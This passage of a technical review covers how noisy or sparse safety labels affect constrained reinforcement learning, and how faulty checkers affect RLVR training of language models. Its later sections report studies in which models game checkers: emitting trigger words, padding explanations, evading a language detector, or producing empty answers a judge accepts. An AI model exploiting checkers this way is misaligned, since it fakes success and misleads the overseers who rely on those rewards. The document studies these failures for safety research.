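where G(x) counts how often x appeared in safe segments and B(x) how often it appeared in unsafe ones. The learned cost function gives x a cost of 1 if the estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a simulated car cruises, approaches a junction, brakes late, runs a red light and leaves the junction. Only the fourth of these five steps is unsafe, but the evaluator rejects the segment, so RLSF labels all five states unsafe. Four of those labels are wrong. Now suppose the same segment occurs three times, and most of its states also turn up in segments that the evaluator accepts:

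| State | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | Estimated chance of being safe | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 9 | 3 | 75% | 0 |
| Approaching the junction | 7 | 3 | 70% | 0 |
| Braking late | 2 | 3 | 40% | 1 |
| Running the red light | 0 | 3 | 0% | 1 |
| Leaving the junction | 4 | 3 | 57% | 0 |

Three of the four safe states appear in more safe segments than unsafe ones, and the learned cost is right about them. The cost function still wrongly flags late braking as unsafe, because it usually comes just before the car runs a light. More data of the same kind would keep the ratio of safe to unsafe segments for late braking at two to three, although Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer as the data grow. The error would disappear if the segments were shorter, or if the car more often braked late and still stopped in time. They concede that it is certain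 to disappear only when each segment is a single state.

They also prove that the learned cost never falls below the true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the budget also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state and that the evaluator never overlooks an unsafe one. The method can tolerate some oversights. If the evaluator misses a random fifth of the segments where the agent runs the red light, the other four-fifths are still labelled unsafe, and the learned cost of running it stays at 1. That cost drops to 0 only if she misses this hazard more than half the time, which is more likely when errors cluster.

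Labeling every state is harder. In RLSF, the evaluator labels only runs that contain enough states missing from the earlier feedback. This saves the evaluator's time, but the agent has to reach an unfamiliar state before anyone can label it.

### What a series of safe labels can rule out

A policy may be unsafe even if it has never received an unsafe label. Suppose each independent run has a probability p of containing a violation. The chance that n runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that n clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

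$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes n independent runs without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of about 3%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a violation.

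The runs must be independent, so a thousand steps of one run do not count as a thousand trials, because each step depends on the one before. The labels must also be right. If the labels miss a random 20% of violations, a hundred clean runs only rule out violation rates above about 3.75%. If they miss every violation of a certain kind, such as collisions with cyclists at dusk, no number of clean runs puts an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

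### Spreading the blame over a run

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, avoids copying a run's label to each of its steps. It estimates P_t, the probability that the run has not violated the constraint by step t, and gives each step a factor f_t, equal to P_t divided by P_{t−1}. The factors multiply to the probability that the whole run of T steps is acceptable:

$$P_T=f_1\times f_2\times\dots\times f_T$$

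The network can only produce factors between 0 and 1, because Low and colleagues assume that later good behaviour cannot undo a violation. Training adjusts the factors until their product is close to 1 for accepted runs and close to 0 for rejected ones. A step common in both kinds of run gets a factor near 1, since a lower factor would make the predictions for accepted runs too low. The network also keeps a summary of the run so far, so the same manoeuvre can have a high factor early in the run and a low one when the agent has nearly exhausted the supervisor's tolerance.

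The cost of a step is −ln f_t. For the car at the junction, the factors might be 1, 0.98, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.99. Their product is 0.18, so the run is probably unacceptable. The corresponding costs are 0, 0.02, 0.05, 1.61 and 0.01, and running the light accounts for nearly all of the total. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum of costs, which a standard constrained algorithm can handle. The developer sets the budget by choosing the share of runs that should be acceptable. In most of the experiments this share is 90%, which gives a budget of −ln 0.9, or 0.105.

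This budget is stricter than requiring 90% of runs to be acceptable on average. Suppose nine runs are certain to be acceptable and a tenth has a 10% chance. On average, 91% of the runs are acceptable, which meets the target. But the tenth run has a cost of 2.3 and the others have a cost of zero, so the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the budget. The discrepancy tends to grow as the predictions vary more from run to run.

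Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, each with a hidden rule that accepted a run if it had no more than 25 unsafe steps. With correct labels, the trained agents stayed within the limit on average in all 12 tasks, with averages between 11.3 and 24.7 unsafe steps. They also stayed within it on average with only 1,000 labelled runs per agent. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that was told the limit and whether each step was unsafe, exceeded 25 on average in five tasks. But agents trained with TraCeS often earned less reward. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged robot runs as fast as a speed limit allows, they averaged a reward of 2,373, against 3,008 for PPO-Lagrangian.

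The labels in these experiments were not very sparse. On the longer tasks, the simulator reported every 20 steps whether the run had exceeded the limit so far, so a run of 1,000 steps could have 50 labels.

### When some of those labels are wrong

To test the effect of errors, Low and colleagues flipped each of these labels, in both directions, with a fixed probability from 0% to 20%. They used four tasks and 1,000 labelled runs per agent. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps, with the standard deviation across trained agents in brackets, and the average reward.

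| Measure | Labels flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | None | 16.3 (4.7) | 18.0 (4.7) | 23.0 (4.0) | 21.4 (4.8) |
| Unsafe steps | 5% | 15.9 (7.8) | 33.9 (20.6) | 21.0 (4.0) | 17.8 (3.1) |
| Unsafe steps | 10% | 24.4 (14.1) | 27.3 (29.2) | 18.8 (8.4) | 11.7 (6.7) |
| Unsafe steps | 20% | 17.2 (18.9) | 49.0 (55.2) | 25.8 (15.0) | 27.4 (35.7) |
| Reward | None | 2,522 | 1,426 | 494 | 566 |
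| Reward | 5% | 2,607 | 1,344 | 469 | 544 |
| Reward | 10% | 2,293 | 1,373 | 364 | 532 |
| Reward | 20% | 2,346 | 1,310 | 310 | 457 |

Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise. They say the number of unsafe steps is near or below the limit in all tasks when up to 10% of labels are wrong, and only slightly higher at 20%. This fits AntRun and CarRun up to 10%, but not Hopper, a one-legged robot that averaged 33.9 unsafe steps when just 5% of labels were wrong. At 20%, Hopper averaged almost twice the limit, and AntRun and CarRun slightly exceeded it.

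The averages also hide how much the agents differed. With 20% of labels flipped, Ant averaged 17.2 unsafe steps, well under the limit of 25. But the standard deviation was 18.9, which is impossible if every agent stayed within the limit, so at least one must have exceeded it. The same is true of Ant with 10% flipped. A developer usually deploys one trained agent, and an acceptable average over several agents doesn't show that this one will stay within the limit.

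Those large spreads also make the size of the effect uncertain. Hopper did worse with 5% of its labels wrong than with 10%, and each average comes from only eight agents, so part of the rise from 18.0 to 49.0 may be chance. The clearest effect of the noise is lost reward, since AntRun's fall from 494 to 310 is much too large to be explained by chance.

Low and colleagues attribute this loss to caution, because noise makes the predictions vary more and the budget stricter than intended. There may also be a simpler reason. By the formula for recorded risk, a flawless run has only an 80% chance of an "acceptable" label when a fifth of labels are flipped. A model that fitted those labels perfectly would put every run below the 90% target, so no policy could satisfy the constraint. But both explanations predict fewer unsafe steps, and with 20% of labels flipped, the AntRun agent became less safe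 as well as losing reward. The noise probably also made the model worse at identifying which steps made a run unacceptable.

The test was fairly easy for the method, because the errors were random and each run had many labels. A correct series of labels switches at most once, from acceptable to violated. If the labels at steps 180 and 220 are "acceptable" and the one at step 200 is "violated", at least one of them must be wrong, and the neighbouring labels help show which. But a human supervisor who misunderstands a whole run would get many of its labels wrong together, and the series would still look consistent.

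### Fewer labels, and a human judge

In another test, Low and colleagues kept the labels correct but spaced them every 40 or 100 steps instead of every 20. Ant's unsafe steps fell from 16.3 to 14.0, and its reward rose. Hopper's unsafe steps rose from 18.0 to 24.5 with labels every 40 steps and to 26.3 with labels every 100. For the two-legged Walker2d, they rose from 22.6 to 29.6 and 28.0 respectively, and its reward fell from 1,657 to 1,380. Low and colleagues suggest that small errors in assigning blame matter more for Walker2d because it has to move close to the speed limit to perform well.

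Whether one label per run is enough depends heavily on the task. With a single label at the end of each run, and 5,000 labelled runs instead of 1,000, Ant averaged 16.6 unsafe steps and CarRun only 6.2. AntRun was just over the limit at 26.6, and HalfCheetah averaged 50.8, with a standard deviation of 51.6.

The study with a human judge was much smaller. A person watched HalfCheetah and marked a run as a violation if the robot fell within 150 steps. Low and colleagues switched off the ordinary reward, so the agents learned only from these labels. They trained three agents per method on 100 labelled runs each. The person judged ten new runs by each agent without knowing which method had trained it. The agents stayed upright in 66.7% of runs with TraCeS, 50.0% with RLSF, and 33.3% with a simple baseline that estimates a cost for each step and a limit.

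TraCeS succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and RLSF in 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study shows that an agent can learn something from a hundred human verdicts, but it provides little evidence about wrong or disputed ones, because falls are easy to see and nobody measured how often the judge erred.

### Turning a stop signal into costs

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns only from recorded runs and cannot ask for more labels. A monitor stops each run at its first unsafe step, so an unsafe run has a label of 1 at its last step and 0 at every earlier step. The steps that led to the danger therefore have the same label as safe steps.

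The method trains a network to predict, after each step, the total cost of the run. A step's new cost is the amount by which it raises the prediction. Suppose the monitor stopped a run at step five and the predictions were 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The steps then cost 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. These add up to 0.9, so the method adds 0.1 to the last step to match the recorded total of 1.

Every run keeps its recorded total, so policies that met the budget before the change still meet it, however bad the network's predictions are. This holds only for undiscounted totals, because a discount factor makes a cost count for more when it is moved to an earlier step. The change gives the agent a warning several steps before the violation, but it also preserves the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor stopped a safe run by accident, the new costs still add up to 1, and if it overlooked a violation,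 they add up to 0.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical danger zone, with 5,000 recorded runs for each. A program supplied the stop signals. They report that violations fell roughly fivefold, with no statistically significant loss of reward. For each method, they tried five budgets with three policies each and reported the policy with the fewest violations, so the figures are better than typical.

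They then corrupted the labels of the driving data in two ways. In one test, they moved each stop signal up to 15 steps earlier or later. In the other, they flipped the labels of a random 20% of whole runs, so unsafe runs lost their stop signal and safe runs gained one at a random step. This second test resembles a supervisor misjudging a run more closely than the scattered flips in the TraCeS experiment do. In both tests, violations rose less with the redistributed costs than with the raw stop signals or with a classifier trained to recognise dangerous steps.

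Redistribution's tolerance of bad timing makes sense, because a late stop signal still leaves the run's total at 1, and the network can learn from many other runs that closing in on another car is dangerous. Its tolerance of runs with flipped labels is more surprising, and the evidence for it is limited. Gelo and colleagues show the outcome only in a bar chart, based on three repetitions of one task. They also kept the budget they had chosen with clean labels, which a developer with only corrupted labels could not have done.

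### Labels for states that nobody has visited

When the data contain only safe behaviour, some methods invent unsafe examples. This is common with the barrier functions that robots use to filter out dangerous actions. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* compares three ways to invent unsafe labels for an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep almost upright without letting it move too fast.

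The first, called in-distribution barrier functions (iDBF), labels a state unsafe if an action the expert probably would not have taken leads to it. On the pendulum, the states it labels unsafe are scattered among the expert's safe ones.

A second method, ROCBF, looks for states at the edge of the region the expert visited and labels them unsafe. This avoids most of the overlap. However, the search also picked out states near the upright position, which is both the goal and the safest state for the pendulum.

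Inverse constraint learning also uses a controller that pursues the expert's goal but ignores safety. If this controller would enter a state that the expert avoids, the expert probably had a reason to avoid it. The method trains a classifier to separate the states the expert visited from those this controller reaches, then uses the classifier to label new simulated runs. On the pendulum, its labels looked the most like the true ones, although the paper's only evidence for this is a visual comparison from a plot.

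The table shows how often the system entered the forbidden region when a filter trained on each set of labels was in control. It also gives results for a simulated drone that must not hit the ground.

| Source of the labels | Pendulum | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| iDBF | 2.8% | 65.7% |
| ROCBF | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| Inverse constraint learning | 0.2% | 17.1% |
| True labels | 0.6% | 1.5% |

On the pendulum, even visibly bad labels produced a filter that worked at least 95% of the time. Label quality mattered far more on the drone, which has six state variables instead of two. The drone crashed more than ten times as often with inverse constraint learning as with training on true labels, although the paper describes the two as comparable. Part of that gap comes from a shortcut used to speed up training. Without the shortcut, the crash rate was 9.3%.

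Inverse constraint learning also depends on the expert having avoided a state for safety reasons. If a driver takes a longer route because she likes the view, the method may label the direct road as dangerous.

### When cautious labels make a filter dangerous

Labelling every unfamiliar state unsafe is meant to err on the side of caution. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, tested this on two simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, which are rewarded for moving forward and penalised whenever they exceed a speed limit. From each safe state in the data, they took random actions, simulated one step and labelled every resulting state unsafe. They trained a filter on these labels and applied it to five controllers.

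The filter made the robots less safe. Swimmer averaged about 30 unsafe steps per run without the filter and 138 with it. Hopper's average rose from about 15 to 20. With a larger network, which might have drawn a finer boundary, Swimmer still averaged 133 and Hopper averaged 38.

Labelling safe states as unsafe caused the filter to miss hazards. The barrier function's slope probably carried little information about danger because neighbouring states had contradictory labels, but the filter still used that slope to correct the robot's actions. Swimmer's average reward rose from 0.32 to 0.45 on a normalised scale, and its violations also increased, so the filter was apparently pushing it to swim faster.

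A filter trained only on the simulator's own labels also increased Swimmer's unsafe steps, to 47, so invented labels were not the only cause. The same filter reduced Hopper's unsafe steps to 8. Swimmer seems to be difficult for learned filters in general. The results also varied by controller. For one of the five, the extreme labels reduced violations on both robots.

Tabbara and Sibai's own method adds no unsafe labels. It trains the barrier function to score unfamiliar states lower than nearby familiar safe states, so the filter favors familiar states without treating all others as forbidden. This reduced the averages to about 12 unsafe steps for Swimmer and 6 for Hopper. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Tabbara and Sibai chose the best settings for each trained model before averaging. They did the same for ordinary iDBF, which still averaged 102 for Swimmer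 and 45 for Hopper.

A more cautious way to fill the gaps is to leave doubtful states unlabeled at first. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* does this for the nine time steps before each collision, when a crash may or may not still be avoidable. The model labels these states during training, using the rule that a safe state must have an action that leads to a familiar, safe state.

The paper tested the resulting filter on a real wheeled robot among pedestrians, after 40 minutes of manual driving, including about 25 minutes of failed runs. The robot succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, compared with 14 for a barrier function trained in the usual way and 26 for the best standard navigation software. The method also differs in how it learns from its examples, so the labels don't account for all of the improvement over the usual barrier function. Its two-trial lead over the standard software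 could be due to chance.

### Learning from safe examples and unlabelled ones

Another way to avoid inventing labels is to leave most states unlabelled. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) treat every state an expert visited as safe. They then train an agent to earn more reward than the expert. An agent that succeeds has probably broken some unknown constraint, but nobody knows at which step, so all of its states remain unlabelled.

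A classifier learns to tell the expert's states from the agent's. It cannot serve as the constraint directly, because many of the agent's states are perfectly safe. Peng and Billard correct for this by assuming that every safe state has the same chance, f, of being among the expert's labelled examples. Then

$$\Pr(\text{labelled}\mid x)=f\times\Pr(\text{safe}\mid x)$$

so a state is more likely safe than not when the classifier's output exceeds f/2 instead of one half. If f is 40%, for example, a state that is certainly safe gets an output of 0.4. A cut-off of one half would forbid it, while the corrected cut-off of 0.2 allows it. This is class-conditional noise in another form. Treating unlabelled states as unsafe mislabels a share 1 − f of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones.

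The assumption requires the expert and the agent to behave alike wherever both are safe. If the expert never used a safe shortcut that the agent takes all the time, the classifier's output there will be close to zero and the constraint will forbid the shortcut. Estimating f from the data also requires a further assumption, such as that the state with the classifier's highest output is certainly safe. Peng and Billard tuned f by hand in their experiments.

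In Peng and Billard's method, the agent stops visiting an area once the constraint forbids it, so the next round of training contains no examples from there. The network may then gradually go back to classifying the area as safe. To prevent this, the method stores the states that looked most unsafe in each round and reuses them in later ones. A wrongly forbidden state can stay in that memory too, so before training the constraint, Peng and Billard discard any run whose reward wasn't higher than the expert's.

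## When does an optimiser exploit a labelling error?

Training changes which states an agent visits, so a learned constraint can be accurate on the examples people labelled but wrong in the situations the trained agent seeks out. Whether this happens depends mainly on how much reward the agent gets in the mislabelled states and whether it can keep returning to them.

### The error on the policy's own path

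Let c be the true cost function and ĉ the one learned from labels. For any policy π, subtracting the two discounted totals step by step gives

$$C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,u)\sim d_\pi}\big[c(s,u)-\hat c(s,u)\big]$$

C(π) and Ĉ(π) are the policy's true and learned expected costs. The distribution d_π gives the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. The labelled data affect the right-hand side only through ĉ, so accuracy on those data matters only to the extent that the policy visits the same state-action pairs.

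Suppose γ is 0.99, which makes the factor in front 100. Developers learn a cost function from recordings of cautious drivers, who squeeze past a cyclist at dusk in 0.1% of steps. The learned function wrongly treats this manoeuvre as safe but is right about everything else, so it is 99.9% accurate on similar recordings. It underestimates the cautious drivers' total cost by only 0.1. But if squeezing past cyclists saves time, a trained agent may do it in 30% of steps. The function then underestimates the agent's total cost by 30, so the agent can meet a budget of 25 with a learned cost of zero and a true cost of 30.

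The agent performs the manoeuvre 300 times as often as the drivers did, which multiplies the error by 300. If the recordings don't contain a state, accuracy on the recordings doesn't limit the error in that state.

False alarms by the learned constraint enter the formula with a minus sign, so for some policies they cancel out the missed hazards. An optimiser tends to undo this cancellation, because it avoids safe states that the constraint wrongly flags as unsafe and moves towards high-reward hazards that the constraint misses.

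### Five wrong labels in a thousand

Suppose an agent must choose one of 1,000 actions. A hundred are unsafe, and each of these has a higher reward than any safe action. The labels wrongly mark five of the unsafe actions as safe but are correct for the other 995 actions, so they are 99.5% accurate. The constraint permits 905 actions, and the agent always chooses the one with the highest reward, which is one of the five mislabelled actions. Correcting four of the five labels raises accuracy to 99.9%, but the agent then chooses the remaining mislabelled action, so its choice is safe only once all five labels are corrected.

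These errors need not follow any pattern. If each of a hundred unsafe actions had an independent 5% chance of being permanently labelled "safe", the chance that at least one was mislabelled would be 99.4%.

The outcome changes if the error is redrawn each time the agent queries a label. An agent that learns the average label then assigns 0.95 to each unsafe action and 0 to each safe one, so under a limit of zero it picks the best safe action. This protection disappears if a filter judges each proposal afresh and the agent can retry without penalty. An unsafe proposal has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

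Whether an optimiser exploits a labelling error depends just as much on the rewards. If unsafe actions have no higher rewards than safe ones on average, and both sets of rewards are drawn from the same range, each permitted action is equally likely to have the highest reward.

| Errors in the labels | Unsafe actions pay | Chance that the choice is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Five, fixed | More than any safe action | 100% |
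| Five, fixed | The same range as safe actions | 0.55% |
| 5% of unsafe actions, redrawn; agent learns the average | More than any safe action | 0% |
| 5% of unsafe actions, redrawn; agent may try 20 times | More than any safe action | 64% |

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, trained an agent in an environment with a similar trap. On a grid of 25 cells, the reward rose towards a goal worth 10, but two corner cells displayed a reward of 11 when their true value was 6. The agent went straight to one of those corners. It collected an average displayed reward of 73 but a true reward of only 48, when 64 was achievable. It learned this route in about a sixth as many episodes as an agent with correct rewards needed to learn the proper one.

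Both examples are harsher than most real cases because they treat every action or cell separately, whereas a learned constraint generalises across similar ones. If the five mislabelled actions resemble the other 95, a classifier may mark all hundred as unsafe, so the agent cannot exploit the errors.

### Evidence from imperfect checkers

The best controlled evidence on exploitation comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model answers a question several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Researchers can deliberately corrupt the checker while tracking the model's true accuracy.

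A checker that accepts a wrong answer is like a label that misses a hazard, and a checker that rejects a right answer is like a label that raises a false alarm. In this part, m is therefore the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, and a is the share of right answers it rejects.

These are studies of noisy rewards, mostly in arithmetic, science and code. None involves training an agent under a safety constraint, so applying their results to constraints is an inference. An especially important difference is that the checker's verdict is usually the whole reward in these experiments, so a wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same reward as a right one. Under a constraint, the task reward comes from elsewhere, and a hazard labelled safe may yield far more reward than any safe alternative.

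### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a common training method that scores each answer against the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ. With random errors, right answers outscore wrong ones by (1 − a − m)/σ on average. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate, p changes over time as

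$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{1-a-m}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Only the factor 1 − a − m can change the sign. If a and m sum to less than one, wrong answers die out, and noise affects how long this takes but not the final accuracy. If they sum to exactly one, the model drifts, and if they sum to more than one, it learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues reproduced this boundary when they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems. Their mathematical model assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, so it doesn't cover cases where one kind of wrong answer always passes.

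In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye measured how much incorrect test results reduced performance over a fixed amount of training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, each with three tests. With a set probability, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. Late in training, average scores were within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. These gaps are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise and above. A small check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, found almost no difference at 30% noise.

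Inverting a whole group is mild noise because it only reverses the comparison between answers, and the error is redrawn each time the same question comes up. When Plesner and colleagues instead corrupted individual answers or test results at a rate of 10%, the best score fell by about four points, although they did only two runs of each. They state that none of these experiments models a checker with persistent blind spots.

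Even random errors don't always have mild effects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. In that case a and m sum to only 0.6, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. The survey also notes that many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. With that penalty, training can settle at a lower accuracy that depends on the noise, and training for longer will not restore the lost accuracy.

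### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker whose errors depended on what the model wrote. The model was trained to add and subtract decimals, and training with a correct checker raised its accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. Flipping rewards at random mostly delayed learning, as in earlier work.

In a further experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to start its answers with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write text that looked like code and make up the code's output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

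To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers with a given phrase had been better or worse than average before the errors took effect. Rewarding a frequent phrase led to a plateau if the phrase went with good answers and to collapse if it went with bad ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers tended to disappear, because the model seldom produced them and correct answers earned the reward without them. Gupta and Joshi add that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

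The average error rate did not predict how much damage the errors did. In another test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the truth, on either side. The model soon learned to give answers in that range, and its accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range so that it lay on only one side of the truth. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the trained models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to answer consistently too high or too low.

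Systematic rejections did less harm. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated words so that the language detector no longer classified them as English. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later. If a checker instead rejects everything in one subject, the model has no such way around it and gets no useful signal in that subject.

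Using a perfect checker for one step in ten made the plateaus temporary. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step, but in most cases the models kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

Researchers planted all the errors above, but models also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a language model checked the answers, and phrases that usually introduce reasoning easily swayed its verdicts. In the end, 94% of the trained model's answers were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the checker accepted. When Plesner and colleagues used a small model as judge, its scores for the trained model kept rising while the true test results fell. The trained model peaked at 70.4%, compared with 87.1% under a larger judge.

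### A checker of access rules

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to safety rules. It used gates that allow or block an AI agent's actions according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. A language model had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. The gates have only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. However, the model only explained decisions and gained nothing from an unsafe action.

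Training with the exact checker raised the average score on new gates from 0.731 to 0.871. One faulty checker gave full marks if the named features were enough to determine the decision, even if the answer also named irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. That checker's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. A checker that worked from a policy with one rule missing did no measurable harm. Its scores were too low, but it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

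Random errors were more harmful than the title suggests. When the checker misread each feature 5% of the time, the score still reached 0.821. At 15%, two runs ended at 0.678 and 0.648, about as low as with the over-generous checker. With ten features, though, a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations. Measured against how often they preferred the worse of two explanations, over-generous checkers did more than twice as much damage as over-strict ones.

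Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The over-generous checker again lowered the score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it.

### Persistent errors that did little damage

Leaky software tests accept the same wrong program every time, so they should ruin training if persistent errors are enough to do so. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, with a design and success criterion fixed in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. The original tests, about three per task, determined one copy's reward, and a separate set of about 105 per task determined the other's. Zhang ran five repetitions and scored both copies on new tasks with the larger set.

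The copy trained on the leaky tests ended only 0.20 percentage points behind. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 that Zhang had set as the limit for a negligible loss. Yet the leaky tests had inflated its training reward by 8.37 points, and a close inspection of 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs found that about 48% were truly wrong. (Most of the others were victims of faults in the larger test set.)

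The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang infers that the leaky tests let through mistakes the model already made but didn't teach it to seek them out. Two other models showed the same pattern, but all three were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger model might still learn to exploit such tests. There are also hints of harm on new tasks whose own tests were leaky, but a handful of tasks accounted for most of the loss of about 1.6 points.

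Wrong answer keys are another persistent error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, results in most settings stayed close to those with clean data. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% replaced, but a Llama model, and Qwen on graph problems, did worse at 50%.

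Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that some earlier work overstated this robustness. They re-examined a mathematics dataset whose answers were supposedly all wrong and found that at least 16.4% were correct, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the comparison had missed an equivalent form. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong answers gave results 8 to 10 points below training on clean data, no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box.

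That criticism applies to studies that used the contaminated dataset, and mainly to claims about extreme noise. It doesn't affect Plesner's flipped test results or Zhang's leaky tests. The losses at low noise rates are also compatible. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, 10% wrong answers reduced performance by 1.5 points. But natural errors can be much more common. Zhu and Kang had to correct 62% of a 600-question sample from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries. Training on the uncorrected version lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%, depending on the model.

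### Are wrongful rejections worse?

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics and found that wrongful rejections lowered accuracy faster than wrongful acceptances. More attempts per question did not close the gap to clean training, and the benefit of extra attempts shrank quickly. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, final accuracy was lower when most errors were acceptances (14.6%) than when most were rejections (16.0%), with a and m summing to 0.7 in both conditions. Accuracy without noise was 20.8%.

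Task difficulty might explain the conflict. In Rad's equation, the noise rates also affect σ, the spread of rewards. If only one answer in ten is right, wrongly accepting 20% of wrong answers cuts the speed of learning to 53% of normal, while wrongly rejecting 20% of right answers cuts it only to 88%. If nine answers in ten are right, the two figures swap. Rad's coding problems were hard for the model, and Mitsuhashi's model probably found school mathematics easier. Neither team tested this explanation.

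These results concern accuracy, which counts wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances as equally bad, but for a constraint one is usually worse than the other. Wrongful rejections may slow training more and still be preferable to an agent that has learned to cause harm.

### What separates harmless errors from exploited ones

To be exploited, an error must not only persist but also give bad behaviour an advantage over good behaviour. Zhang's errors persisted but did little damage. A correct program and an accepted wrong one earned the same reward, so when a group contained both, training did not favour the wrong one. The leaky tests also accepted different mistakes from one another. The word "python", by contrast, earned full marks on every question, and using it was easier than learning arithmetic.

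Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this effect in a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the checker's error rate constant by having it always accept one wrong answer per problem. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but left it at 16% when all 64 shared one. With a more common training method, the share rose by 66 percentage points when all the problems shared a wrong answer.

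The pattern arises because the network uses the same weights for every problem. Each problem where a wrong answer is marked correct makes the network more likely to give that answer everywhere, and each problem where it is marked wrong makes the network less likely to. The other problems therefore counteract an isolated error, but not one they share. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, this effect disappeared. They hypothesise that it explains why studies of larger models disagree. In their own experiments, whether an error grew or shrank also depended on the learning rate.

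Whether an optimiser exploits an error also depends on how often the model makes the mistake at the start. In a small experiment, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that acceptance rose while correctness fell when the exploit's starting frequency was 0.5. At 0.1, both rose throughout. This is consistent with Egashira's experiments, in which rare phrases died out, but it gives little reassurance about capable models, which may produce a greater variety of exploits. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained any model with more than 32 billion parameters.

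For a safety constraint, the missed hazards that are easiest to exploit are therefore those that follow a rule the agent can learn. If raters overlook every cyclist at dusk, a driving agent can benefit from the same unsafe behaviour on thousands of roads. Correct labels on similar scenes would probably outweigh the errors if raters instead missed one cyclist in twenty at random. The TraCeS experiments flipped labels at random, so they are weak evidence about systematic errors.

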